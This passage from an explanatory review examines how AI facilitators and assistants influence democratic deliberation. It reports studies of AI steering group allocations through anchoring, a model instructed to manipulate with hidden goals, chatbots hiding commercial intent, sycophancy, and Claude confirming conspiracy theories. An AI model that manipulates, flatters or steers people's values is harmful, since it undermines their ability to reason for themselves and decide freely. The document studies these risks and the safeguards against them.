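| Participants' words | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Facilitator's words | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality of turns (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "Felt heard" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

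Neither facilitator improved agreement significantly. Agreement had little room to improve, since more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended with a perfect agreement score.

The facilitators changed where the money went, even though they made no apparent difference to the agreement scores. In the final allocations, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. With three charities in a round, the average share is a third, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical charity's share.

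Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering", meaning a measured shift relative to groups without a facilitator. They did not test whether participants would have endorsed the shift on reflection.

### How a repeated proposal can become the decision

The researchers attribute this to facilitators' tendency to restate the splits participants propose. If one person suggests an extreme split and the facilitator repeats it, the number can become an anchor, a starting point the others don't move far from. Repetition by an apparently neutral party may also make the proposal seem more reasonable.

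A transcript from the first study shows what this can look like. Three people had to divide the money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One wanted a 40/40/20 split. Another had given half to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but was happy to change. The facilitator restated both splits, and the first person then offered to switch to 50/50/0. The facilitator named that split in each of its next four messages, and in the last one it declared the split the group's decision. It had twice asked whether anyone saw a case for giving the orphans something, and nobody did. All three had preferred animals from the start, so they might have chosen that split anyway.

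A facilitator can also make mistakes that the group has no time to notice. In another transcript, GPT-5 mini opened the discussion by listing three splits before anyone had proposed one, and a participant picked from the list. It then kept averaging people's figures, including its own earlier compromise, which a participant had accepted. Near the end, somebody asked for 40, 40 and 20, with the 20 for the rainforest charity. The facilitator entered 40 for that charity instead, and four seconds before the discussion ended, it proposed giving the charity 21% when the correct average was 14%.

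Both facilitators had only the brief instruction, and the researchers picked the transcripts to illustrate different patterns. The stricter facilitators in the second study presumably made fewer suggestions of their own, but they could still choose which of the participants' ideas to return to.

Anchoring helps explain why the shifts were larger for charities on which groups without a facilitator differed most, since there would be more outlying proposals to repeat. It explains less well why the average for the Global Fund for Women fell. Repeating extreme proposals should push a charity's result up in some groups and down in others, so the average would fall only if the extreme proposals were mostly low. They may have been, or the model may have had some other tendency that isn't visible in the transcripts. Testing a facilitator that repeated people's reasons but never their numbers would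 help distinguish between these explanations.

### The strength of the evidence for a shift

Parisi and colleagues designed their study to measure agreement and describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. But they report the falls at p < 0.001. If the facilitators had no effect, the chance of even one result that extreme among 18 would be less than 2%, so the number of comparisons is not enough to dismiss the finding.

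A bigger concern is that people in the same group influence each other. Each charity came up once per group, so each facilitator's figure for it is based on roughly 75 groups, or 225 people. Members usually finished with nearly the same allocation, so 225 people provide little more information than 75 groups. If the statistical test treated them as 225 independent people, a p-value of 0.001 could really be about 0.06. The comparison also used final allocations, so it did not adjust for groups that happened to like the charity less before the discussion.

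A facilitator told to stay neutral can therefore plausibly move a group's decision, but the size of the shift is much less certain. The experiment had no human facilitator, so it doesn't show how AI compares with people. Five minutes is also very short compared with a citizens' assembly, whose members have weekends to reconsider a number they accepted too quickly, although an early anchor might also shape everything they discuss afterwards.

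### Feeling included

In the second study, participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. The most common reason overall, given in 196 comments, was that it made the discussion more inclusive. Participants cited this more often than the structure that the summaries gave or the quality of the questions. People who preferred no facilitator did not mention inclusion.

Yet turns were no more evenly spread with a facilitator than without one. Participants wrote slightly less, and the summarising facilitator wrote more than all three of them combined. The imbalance was greater in the first study, where Gemini averaged about 540 words per round and the three humans wrote 116. Parisi and colleagues call the mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

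It may be a little strong to say that facilitators gave participants an impression of inclusion. Participants rated how far they had felt heard immediately after each round, and the average was no higher with a facilitator. The evidence for the impression comes instead from the reasons people gave at the end for preferring a facilitator. The article also says that participants trusted the process more when a facilitator was present, but the survey had no question about trust, and satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions.

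Equal turns are also an imperfect measure, because a quiet member may need only one turn if the facilitator makes sure that the others respond to it. The results do show that preference is a poor test of a facilitator, since participants preferred a process that brought no measurable gain in agreement or equality and may have shifted their decision. The people who said the allocation mattered most to them were also the least likely to prefer having no facilitator. Members of a real mini-public probably care more than paid participants about how money is shared among charities, so they might welcome an AI facilitator even more readily.

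### Groups that have to pool what they know

Other experiments have used tasks with a right answer, so researchers can tell whether a facilitator improved the decision. In a hidden-profile task, each group member has some information the others lack, and nobody can identify the best option without learning what the others know. Groups tend to do badly because they spend their time discussing facts everybody already has.

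In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 five-person groups ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a written reminder to share information, some had a sixth participant as an untrained facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as the facilitator. The researchers told neither kind of facilitator anything about the cities.

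| | No help | Reminder | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups helped by the AI brought more facts into the discussion than groups in any other condition, about three more than groups without help. This may be partly because the AI addressed particular members more often, in about 68% of its messages compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. The additional facts are better evidence of inclusion than comments about feeling included, since they show that members who might otherwise have contributed nothing did contribute.

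It didn't lead to better decisions. The differences in the lower row of the table could easily be chance. If the groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI would have chosen the best city, but only 23% did. Every member's own information favoured the same wrong city, and groups seem to have given too much weight to what their members first learned about it and too little to what came up in discussion.

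Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a clear benefit. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. After each message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus. It intervened only if a score was high enough. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others each member had a private assistant.

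Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with one. The second figure was the same for the shared facilitator and the private assistants. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not have revealed the right choice.

Several things might explain why this facilitator succeeded where the earlier one had not. It was a newer model that chose when to speak, whereas GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds. It also argued against early agreement, which may help people use facts that don't fit their first impression. The task was also easier in that the members' information pointed to three different candidates, so they had no shared mistake to overcome. An assembly in which nearly everyone arrives with the same misconception would be more like the groups choosing a city.

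A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whoever they chose, and their members wrote about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate. So part of the improvement may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two had already chosen the right candidate.

Winning over the last dissenter is useful when there is a right answer and she has it wrong. On a value question, she may understand every fact but give more weight to something the other two members care less about. A facilitator that had learned to produce unanimity on hiring tasks would then be pressing her to give up a legitimate view. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their kind of facilitation helps where no correct answer exists.

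Some of its techniques could still be useful when there is no right answer, such as encouraging a quiet member or raising an argument that the group has neglected. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that an AI participant widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI. A wider range gives people more to consider without telling them what to conclude, although a person or model still has to choose which arguments to add.

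### Automated moderation in longer deliberations

Most of these experiments involved strangers typing to each other for a few minutes. Stanford's deliberation platform, which the Chilean Senate used, provides evidence from a setting much closer to a mini-public. Participants talk by video, ideally in groups of 8 to 15, usually as part of a deliberative poll. More than 30,000 people took part between 2018 and 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026).

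The software manages turns and the agenda and sends quiet members private reminders, but it doesn't talk to the group as a chatbot would. The designers modelled it on the human moderators of deliberative polls, who are trained to keep their opinions to themselves. It doesn't press the group to agree, because a deliberative poll doesn't require agreement.

A trial in Finland randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A second trial, in Nepal, used an audio-only version and mostly confirmed this under harder technical conditions. Tessler and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which participants rated discussions on the platform as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered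 opposing arguments.

This is the most reassuring evidence about automated facilitation, because the participants deliberated properly and the comparison was with human moderators. However, Gelauff and colleagues report results from a platform they built, and both trials were still under review when they wrote. Similar shifts under human and automated moderators also don't show that moderation had no influence, because comparing the two would miss any effect they share.

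The results also apply to a facilitator that mostly leaves the content alone. The platform goes further in one respect, because when it encourages someone to speak, it can suggest the argument the group has discussed least. This could bring a neglected point of view into the discussion, and the participant is free to ignore the suggestion. But the group hears the argument from one of its own members and may never learn that the software suggested it.

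## How to tell learning from steering

People come to a deliberative poll to learn about a question and to hear from those who disagree, so a change of mind may be the purpose of the process and not a sign that something went wrong. The same is true when an AI system helps them. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that if developers rewarded models for leaving users' views unchanged, the models might stop people from changing their minds even when those people wanted to.

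The size of a shift is not much help either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons that a person can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Manipulation always does what the paper calls process harm, because it doesn't respect people's right to think for themselves. It does outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Because an organiser can't check answers to value questions against a known correct answer, they have to look mainly at the process.

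The Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was not told to use such techniques and was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards.

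In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two. Somebody who saw only the opinions before and after could not have told which version people had talked to. (On health products, the manipulative version did reverse more people's preferences, so this may not hold for every subject.)

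Instead of measuring the shift, an organiser could check whether the information was accurate, whether people knew about the influence, whether they stood by their new view later, whether the assistant treated political sides alike, or whether it moved people in the way a fair human process would. Each of these tests gets some cases wrong.

### Accuracy of the information

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to check, and a very inaccurate assistant should not be used in a deliberation. But the summary that led the citizen on the gene-editing panel to reverse their vote contained only true sentences. An assistant can also influence a judgment without making any checkable factual claim.

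*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an assistant convinces them that the forest is only degraded scrubland, a fact-checker can catch the error. But the person might know that the forest matters ecologically and still come to accept, without noticing the pressure, that economic needs should override protecting it. A fact-checker would then find no error, even though the judgment might not be the person's own.

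A harmless assistant can also fail the test. If it gives the wrong year for a court ruling, it has made a mistake, but it probably hasn't changed anyone's view of abortion.

### Awareness of the influence

People can resist an influence more easily if they know about it, but they are often unaware of it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports how well shoppers could identify the products a chatbot was promoting. Each shopper's score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

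| Shopping chatbot | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Promotes sponsored products | 17.9% |
| Promotes them and hides its intent | 9.5% |
| Promotes them with explicit labels | 35.1% |

People did poorly even with sponsorship labels. The researchers suggest that participants may not have connected the labels with possible bias in the chatbot.

It is also unclear how much awareness protects people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it intends to persuade them. But in the experiments with biased writing suggestions, warnings made no difference, so awareness doesn't rule out steering. This may be because people can discount what an open advocate says, whereas a suggestion they accept becomes part of their own text.

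A person's lack of awareness of an influence doesn't prove that it steered them. Suppose a panel member learns from the assistant how clinics screen embryos, forgets where she learned it, and relies on it when she votes. She has learned something, even though she couldn't name the influence. Disclosure might hinder learning if it leads people to discount good arguments along with bad ones.

### Endorsement on later reflection

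The idea of steering refers to reasons people would endorse on reflection, so it seems natural to ask them afterwards. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote rules based on this idea and had a language model apply them to real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot.

They were studying disempowerment, which they say happens when a conversation leaves a person with less accurate beliefs, or with value judgments or actions that don't reflect the person's own values. They call the effect on value judgments "value judgment distortion". They accept that people legitimately refine their values through dialogue, so their rules have to separate distortion from what they call "genuine moral learning".

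| What the conversation shows | Classification |
| --- | --- |
| The user took on a moral view from the AI and later disowns it, blaming the AI's influence | Distortion |
| The user thought the AI's view over and feels that the new position is their own | Moral learning |
| The AI corrected a factual mistake and the user's judgment changed as a result | Appropriate correction |
| The user regrets how an action turned out, but not the value behind it | Not value distortion |
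| The user seems to defer to the AI, but it isn't clear whether they took on its values | Unknown |

The rules also list two milder signs of learning, which are that the user argued back, or says "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". The second seems a little harsh on people who give credit for a good argument. A member of a citizens' jury might well say "you convinced me" to another member, and nobody would think she had lost her own values.

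Sharma and colleagues applied the rules to about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found no actual distortion of value judgments, but they found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

Their method almost certainly doesn't catch every case. If it did, finding none in 1.5 million would put the true rate below roughly 1 in 500,000. The method counted a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone who comes to regret a moral view months later will rarely go back to tell the chatbot. The researchers could check their classifiers for beliefs and actions against a few real examples, but they found none for value distortion. They say the result is not evidence that such distortion doesn't occur.

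Steering is easier to notice when it leads to an action, because actions have consequences. People who sent a partner a message Claude had drafted often regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". A change in how someone weighs an embryo's interests seldom prompts that kind of regret.

The researchers measured the potential for distortion more directly by looking for conversations in which people handed their moral judgments to the AI. Anthropic puts the severe form, in which a user systematically relies on the AI's moral judgment over their own, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and the mild form at about 1 in 70. At the severe rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such cases daily. In the moderate and severe cases, nearly all the users asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few argued with the answer. So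 an assistant in a mini-public might gain influence over members' values mostly because members ask it what to think.

Endorsement is a flawed test because people can endorse views they were steered into. In the same study, some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most showed no regret and went on believing, so they would presumably have said they endorsed their new views.

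User ratings have the same problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs of distorted beliefs got better ratings than average. Conversations with signs of distorted values or actions got worse ones, but this is weak evidence that users can recognise such distortion, because the researchers had looked for regret when they classified them. (That result also implies that the classifier flagged some cases of value distortion among the rated conversations, though the researchers had found no clear example for checking it.)

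The test can also wrongly count learning as distortion. Suppose a panel member changes his mind about gene editing for good reasons, goes home to a family that is appalled, and decides that the assistant talked him into it. Under the rules this could count as distortion, although his family may have influenced his second change of mind more than the assistant influenced his first. And because the outcome of reflection depends on the path it takes, a member who is still happy with her new view might have been just as happy with a different one.

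Sharma and colleagues also don't count it as value distortion when the AI mainly agrees with moral judgments the user already holds, because the values are the user's own. That is reasonable for someone who wants support after a breakup, but the gap matters more for deliberation than for private advice. A panel member whose assistant agrees with her all weekend may vote without having heard a serious argument against her view.

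### Balance across political sides

An organiser who worries about political bias could require an assistant to give both sides equal space, or to move people left and right by equal amounts. Either rule is easy to explain to the public, and critics on both sides could check whether it was followed.

This test would penalise an assistant for helping people learn whenever the evidence favours one side. In the British trial of chatbots and search engines, both tools moved people towards progressive views while improving their knowledge. If the facts supported those views, an assistant could have passed the test only by withholding some of them.

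Some assistants also pass the test when they should fail. Suppose half of a panel leans left and half leans right, and a flattering assistant moves everyone 10 points further in the direction they already lean. The average doesn't change and neither side gains an advantage, but the two halves are now 20 points further apart. Many value questions also don't divide people neatly into left and right. The progressive Christians and Muslims in the Minnesota coalition disagreed about abortion while campaigning together on other issues.

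### Resemblance to a fair human process

The remaining approach is to ask what would have happened if the same people had deliberated with each other. Hewitt and colleagues based DeliberationBench on this idea. It compares the effect of AI conversations with the results of deliberative polls. People who disagree about taxes can accept this comparison if they agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change people's minds, even if they disagree about which way an assistant should move opinion.

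The benchmark assumes that most opinion change in a poll comes from good influences, such as new information and discussion with opponents. Participants do tend to know more by the end.

The researchers based their benchmark on four polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Three were from the America in One Room series and covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The fourth was the American part of Meta's forum on AI chatbots. The four polls provided 65 proposals, such as a wealth tax, new nuclear plants, and letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. More than half were about chatbots.

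In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for about 10 minutes on average. In these conversations, the researchers' only instruction to the model was to keep its name and maker secret. The remaining participants, the control group, talked about travel.

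For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the AI conversations with the average shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so merely chatting with an AI or answering the questions twice doesn't explain it.

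These p-values suggest that the association is real, but they don't show how strong it is. Random variation in both the polls and the experiment would make it look weaker than it is. The association also held among supporters of each party, and among people who started with different opinions.

The two processes differed in what they did to disagreement.

| Change after the process (0–10 scale) | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
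| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on US policy, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The spread of opinions rose significantly after the AI conversations (p < 0.01). But the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The partisan gap narrowed significantly in the polls (p = 0.02), while its tiny increase after the AI conversations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). So there is no sign that talking to an AI brought people closer together, and only weak evidence that it drove them apart.

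Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, since a model may agree with its user more readily than a political opponent would. They did not test this. A simpler explanation is that people talking to a chatbot don't meet their opponents, as people in a poll do.

### Same direction, different process

An invented example shows how the average can match while the processes differ. Four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. After a deliberative poll, their ratings are 4, 5, 6 and 7. If they had talked to an AI instead, their ratings would have been 2, 4, 7 and 9. The average is 5.5 in both cases, so a comparison of average shifts would show no difference. But the poll made the doubters less doubtful, while the AI would have left the doubters' ratings unchanged and made the supporters more enthusiastic.

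Even if every individual ended up with the same view, they might have reached it for different reasons. Suppose a poll's participants become more favourable to nuclear power after questioning experts about waste and accidents. An assistant could produce the same shift by listing the benefits and not mentioning waste. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model makes people's factual beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

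All four polls took place before these models came out, so the models' training text may also have included the results, or articles by people who agreed with them. In the Korean simulations, every model could state what the real panel had recommended. A model that favoured the known result would do well on this benchmark without helping anyone deliberate. A fairer test would use a poll whose results appeared only after the AI conversations.

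The six models affected people's views in very similar ways. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this encouraging, and it does make it less likely that one company's model has an unusual influence. But models with a shared slant would also have similar effects, so the similarity doesn't show that the influence is good. Users rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others, yet it changed their views about as much.

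### The limits of the yardstick

Experts choose what goes into a poll's briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make this choice from a "view from nowhere". If the briefing for a poll on climate policy leaned one way, an assistant that leaned the same way would score well and a more balanced one might score badly.

The benchmark also depends somewhat on chance, and the comparison assumes that another random sample of Americans would have shifted in much the same way after deliberating. Hewitt and colleagues also note that all their data come from the United States, and that people from traditions outside Western liberal democracy may not share its idea of good influence.

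Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and several other subjects because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They expect many of the 65 proposals to need new polls soon.

An assistant may sometimes do better than the poll, and the benchmark would count this against it. Suppose research since 2021 showed that an energy source was much safer than experts had believed. An assistant that explained this research might raise support for the energy source, even though the poll had lowered it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference individually. They would worry most about differences that benefit the company behind the model, which could arise when a chatbot discusses how much freedom chatbots should have.

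For these reasons, they don't want developers to train models to match the polls or to aim for a perfect correlation. They treat a zero correlation, and especially a negative one, as a sign that something may be wrong. This modest use seems right. The positive result makes it less likely that these six models were pushing Americans away from the views they would have reached through deliberation, but a good score can't show that a particular assistant was fair on a particular question.

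Running a human experiment for every new model would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users for routine checks and bring in real people when a result looks unusual. They intend to validate the simulation against experimental data first, and it may need a lot of work. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested five leading models as simulated survey respondents who receive balanced information. None revised its opinions the way people do in deliberative polls, and the failures were concentrated in questions tied to people's identity. Simulated users would therefore probably be least reliable on partisan disagreement, which is where the AI conversations looked least like the polls.

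## Safeguards against steering, and how well they work

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can build the neutral assistant an organiser worried about steering might want. People disagree about where the neutral point lies, the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They think developers can still get closer to neutrality, and they describe eight ways of trying. The table applies these to the citizen on the panel, who asks her assistant whether the law should allow gene editing.

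| Approach | What she gets | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | No answer | She learns nothing |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as what the law says now | It may look like support for the current law |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable positions | Somebody has to decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | An answer with a label describing its slant | The slant can still influence her |
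| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | Everyone may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | An assistant that shares her own leaning | She hears less from the other side |
| System transparency | Documents on the assistant's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Their answers may confuse her |

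Reflective neutrality would defeat the purpose of a panel, whose members come to hear from people who disagree with them. Reasonable pluralism suits a briefing best, and some models could provide it in 2025. Fisher and colleagues found that GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 21%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, however, and people who checked a sample agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. An answer can also present both sides but give one better arguments, so an organiser needs other safeguards too.

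### Warnings

The organiser can warn members at almost no cost, by printing a notice or adding a label to the assistant's answers. The hope is that members will discount slanted framing and look for what the assistant left out. But warnings made no difference in the experiments with biased writing suggestions, and Fisher and colleagues cite research in which a model's bias still influenced people who knew about it.

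Part of the problem may be that people don't know what to do with a warning like "this AI may be biased". The citizen who saw one benefit and three harms needed to know that benefits were missing. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and their possible sources, such as the training data. A panel could use a more specific label, for example "in our tests, this assistant mentioned harms twice as often as benefits". The citizen could then ask for more benefits. This might work better than a general warning, but somebody has to measure the slant first, and a model's slant on gene editing may differ from its slant on taxes.

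### Several assistants

Using assistants from different developers protects against a slant peculiar to one model, whether in its choice of facts or its framing. An organiser could give each member two assistants so that the member can compare their answers, or give each table a different assistant so that some of the slants cancel out across the assembly.

How much this helps depends on what the models have in common. Suppose every model shares a slant of 3 points on a 100-point scale, and each also has a slant of its own, typically 4 points in either direction. A single assistant will typically be off by

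$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$$

points. With four assistants the figure is

$$\sqrt{3^2+\tfrac{4^2}{4}}\approx 3.6,$$

and no number of assistants will bring it below 3.

The lean that models share may be large. The six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects on people's views, and Fisher and colleagues report that most models at the time leaned liberal. Their formal definition of diversity requires only that the models' answers differ by more than some threshold, so four models could meet it while all leaning liberal by different amounts. An organiser should therefore test which way each model leans on the panel's topic, and not just count how many developers the models come from.

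An organiser can instruct one assistant to argue for a proposal and another to argue against it. This mainly protects against omissions, because each can raise what the other leaves out. Debates between two AI systems helped people judge factual claims about COVID-19, but on a value question the better debater may win on skill alone. If one model argues both sides, its leaning may make one case stronger, so people who hold each view should check their side's arguments before the panel hears them.

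Two opposing assistants may also limit the panel to two options. If one argued for allowing gene editing and the other for forbidding it, neither might mention licensed clinics, the option the citizen and her neighbour could have agreed on.

### A choice of options

Enríquez and colleagues recommend in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI offer several options, because a single recommendation can become an anchor, but they don't test this. A list can also be an anchor, as when a participant in Parisi and colleagues' experiment picked a split from the facilitator's opening list.

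It would help if members wrote down their own options before seeing the AI's list, and the ballot could leave room for proposals on neither list. The wording of each option can still make one look more moderate than another, so members who favour an option could write its description themselves.

### Corrections and human checks

People know what they meant, so they are well placed to correct a summary of their own views. After participants criticised the Habermas Machine's initial drafts, its revised drafts gave minority opinions more weight. But people often skip optional corrections, as most Habermolt users did. Participants also can't correct a summary of evidence they haven't read.

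Staff or outside experts can check that kind of text against its sources. If they go through the summary sentence by sentence, they will catch invented facts but miss omissions. To find omissions, they have to start from the sources, for example by drawing submissions at random and looking for each one's main point in the summary. If the summary has lost the main point of 5% of submissions, a check of 30 will find at least one such case with probability

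$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%.$$

Checking a summary against 30 randomly chosen submissions might take an afternoon, but it is much less likely to reveal a missing rare view than a missing common one. If a summary of the Irish submissions had left out a point that only 27 of the 13,500 made, a check of 30 would have caught the omission about 6% of the time. A checker who shares the model's slant may also miss a problem, so it would be better to use two checkers who disagree about the question.

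### Published records and reruns

If the organiser publishes the assistant's instructions, outsiders can check whether they favour a side. If the organiser also publishes the conversations, critics can count how often the assistant told members about each benefit and harm. Those counts would reveal a one-sided selection that can't be seen in any single answer.

Neither record shows why a model picked up a slant in training. Enríquez and colleagues also point out that a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works. Publishing members' questions may also reveal their politics, health or family circumstances. Even if the organiser removes names, some members will probably ask less when they know strangers will read their questions.

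With good records, the organiser can also give the same submissions, transcripts and instructions to another developer's model and compare the summaries or draft recommendations. This costs little, but it tests only the AI's text. To find out whether the assembly would have reached the same conclusion, the organiser needs another panel to deliberate with the new text.

Reaching the same conclusion in a rerun with a second model is weak evidence against steering if both models have the same leanings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all conclusions are sound and half result from steering, and that sound ones survive a rerun 90% of the time.

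| Second model | Steered conclusions that survive | Chance that a surviving conclusion is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated leanings | 20% | 82% |
| Similar leanings | 80% | 53% |

In the second case the organiser has learned almost nothing, since the chance was 50% before the rerun. A conclusion that fails the rerun is still worth investigating. A more demanding rerun would use a model that leans the other way on the topic, or a briefing that people wrote without AI.

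### Designs that work with disagreement

The safeguards so far mostly try to limit an assistant's influence. Another approach is to have AI prepare people to disagree with each other.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a University of Oxford prototype in which a person discusses an issue such as abortion or immigration with an AI opponent. They want people to understand their own values better, and don't count a move to the middle as success. They point out that someone who goes from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the AI.

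1. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or amends.
3. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, with core values, firm commitments and specific claims.
4. A third agent argues from that profile, and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or about values.
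5. Other agents analyse the conversation. They list points of agreement and disagreement, and assess how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

The profile is meant to prevent sycophancy. Without it, the opponent might gradually adopt the user's wording and assumptions, leaving the user to argue against a weak version of the other side. The second step gives users a chance to correct the AI, although Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that people who use the system often may start to describe their values in its vocabulary. The last step could also influence users, because someone who scores low on acknowledging uncertainty may feel pressure to concede more next time.

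Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed the risks that opposing arguments might harden people's views, that users might treat the conversation as a contest, and that the AI opponents might represent only a narrow range of moral outlooks. The prototype can't search for evidence, so it could not replace a briefing. The developers have published its instructions and code but have not yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values.

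de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, propose something similar for groups. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They draw on a theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. If so, a group may cover the arguments well when each member makes the best case for their own side and the others look for flaws.

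De Jong and colleagues describe a process in which members first develop their ideas without AI. A language model helps them express and support those ideas, then raises the objections they are likely to meet. After that, the members argue with each other. De Jong and colleagues don't want AI to be the main critic, because it has nothing at stake and people may defer to it.

The first step protects well against an assistant's choice of options and framing, since members already have their own. The second step is riskier, because biased writing suggestions changed the opinions of people who used them. But Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI rephrasing improved conversations between political opponents without shifting their policy views. This may be because the AI reworded messages without supplying arguments. If so, an organiser could let an assistant improve members' wording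 but not add reasons or examples, a stricter rule than de Jong and colleagues propose.

Their proposal, which they haven't tested, also assumes that people disagree but share an interest in the truth. On a value question, members can expose each other's factual errors and still have no common answer to find. If seven members of a panel of eight agree at the start, the panel will hear seven strong cases for one side and one for the other.

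### The Waves trial in Camden

The London borough of Camden tried several tools in a real process on adult social care between September 2025 and March 2026. The process was the first trial of Waves, a deliberation model led by the think tank Demos that alternates between mass online participation and a small panel. More than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care. A panel of 41 then heard from experts and discussed the priorities, more than 550 residents commented on the results, and 30 panel members returned to draft conclusions. The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff time, reporting and evaluation.

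Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives a frank account of the tools.

| Tool | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remesh | Collect priorities and predict where residents agree | The council used the responses but not the predictions, because of unresolved technical queries |
| PSi | Run audio discussions and votes with fewer facilitators | It still needed some human facilitation, and staff had to review its AI analysis |
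| KnowMore | Answer questions from a fixed set of trusted documents, with references | Very few participants used it |

KnowMore used vetted sources and gave references, two of the protections that critics of AI assistants usually want. Participants said they ignored it because they had no time, didn't find it useful, didn't think of it or weren't comfortable with the interface. An organiser can't assume that members will use the official assistant, and vetting it achieves little if they ask their own chatbots at home.

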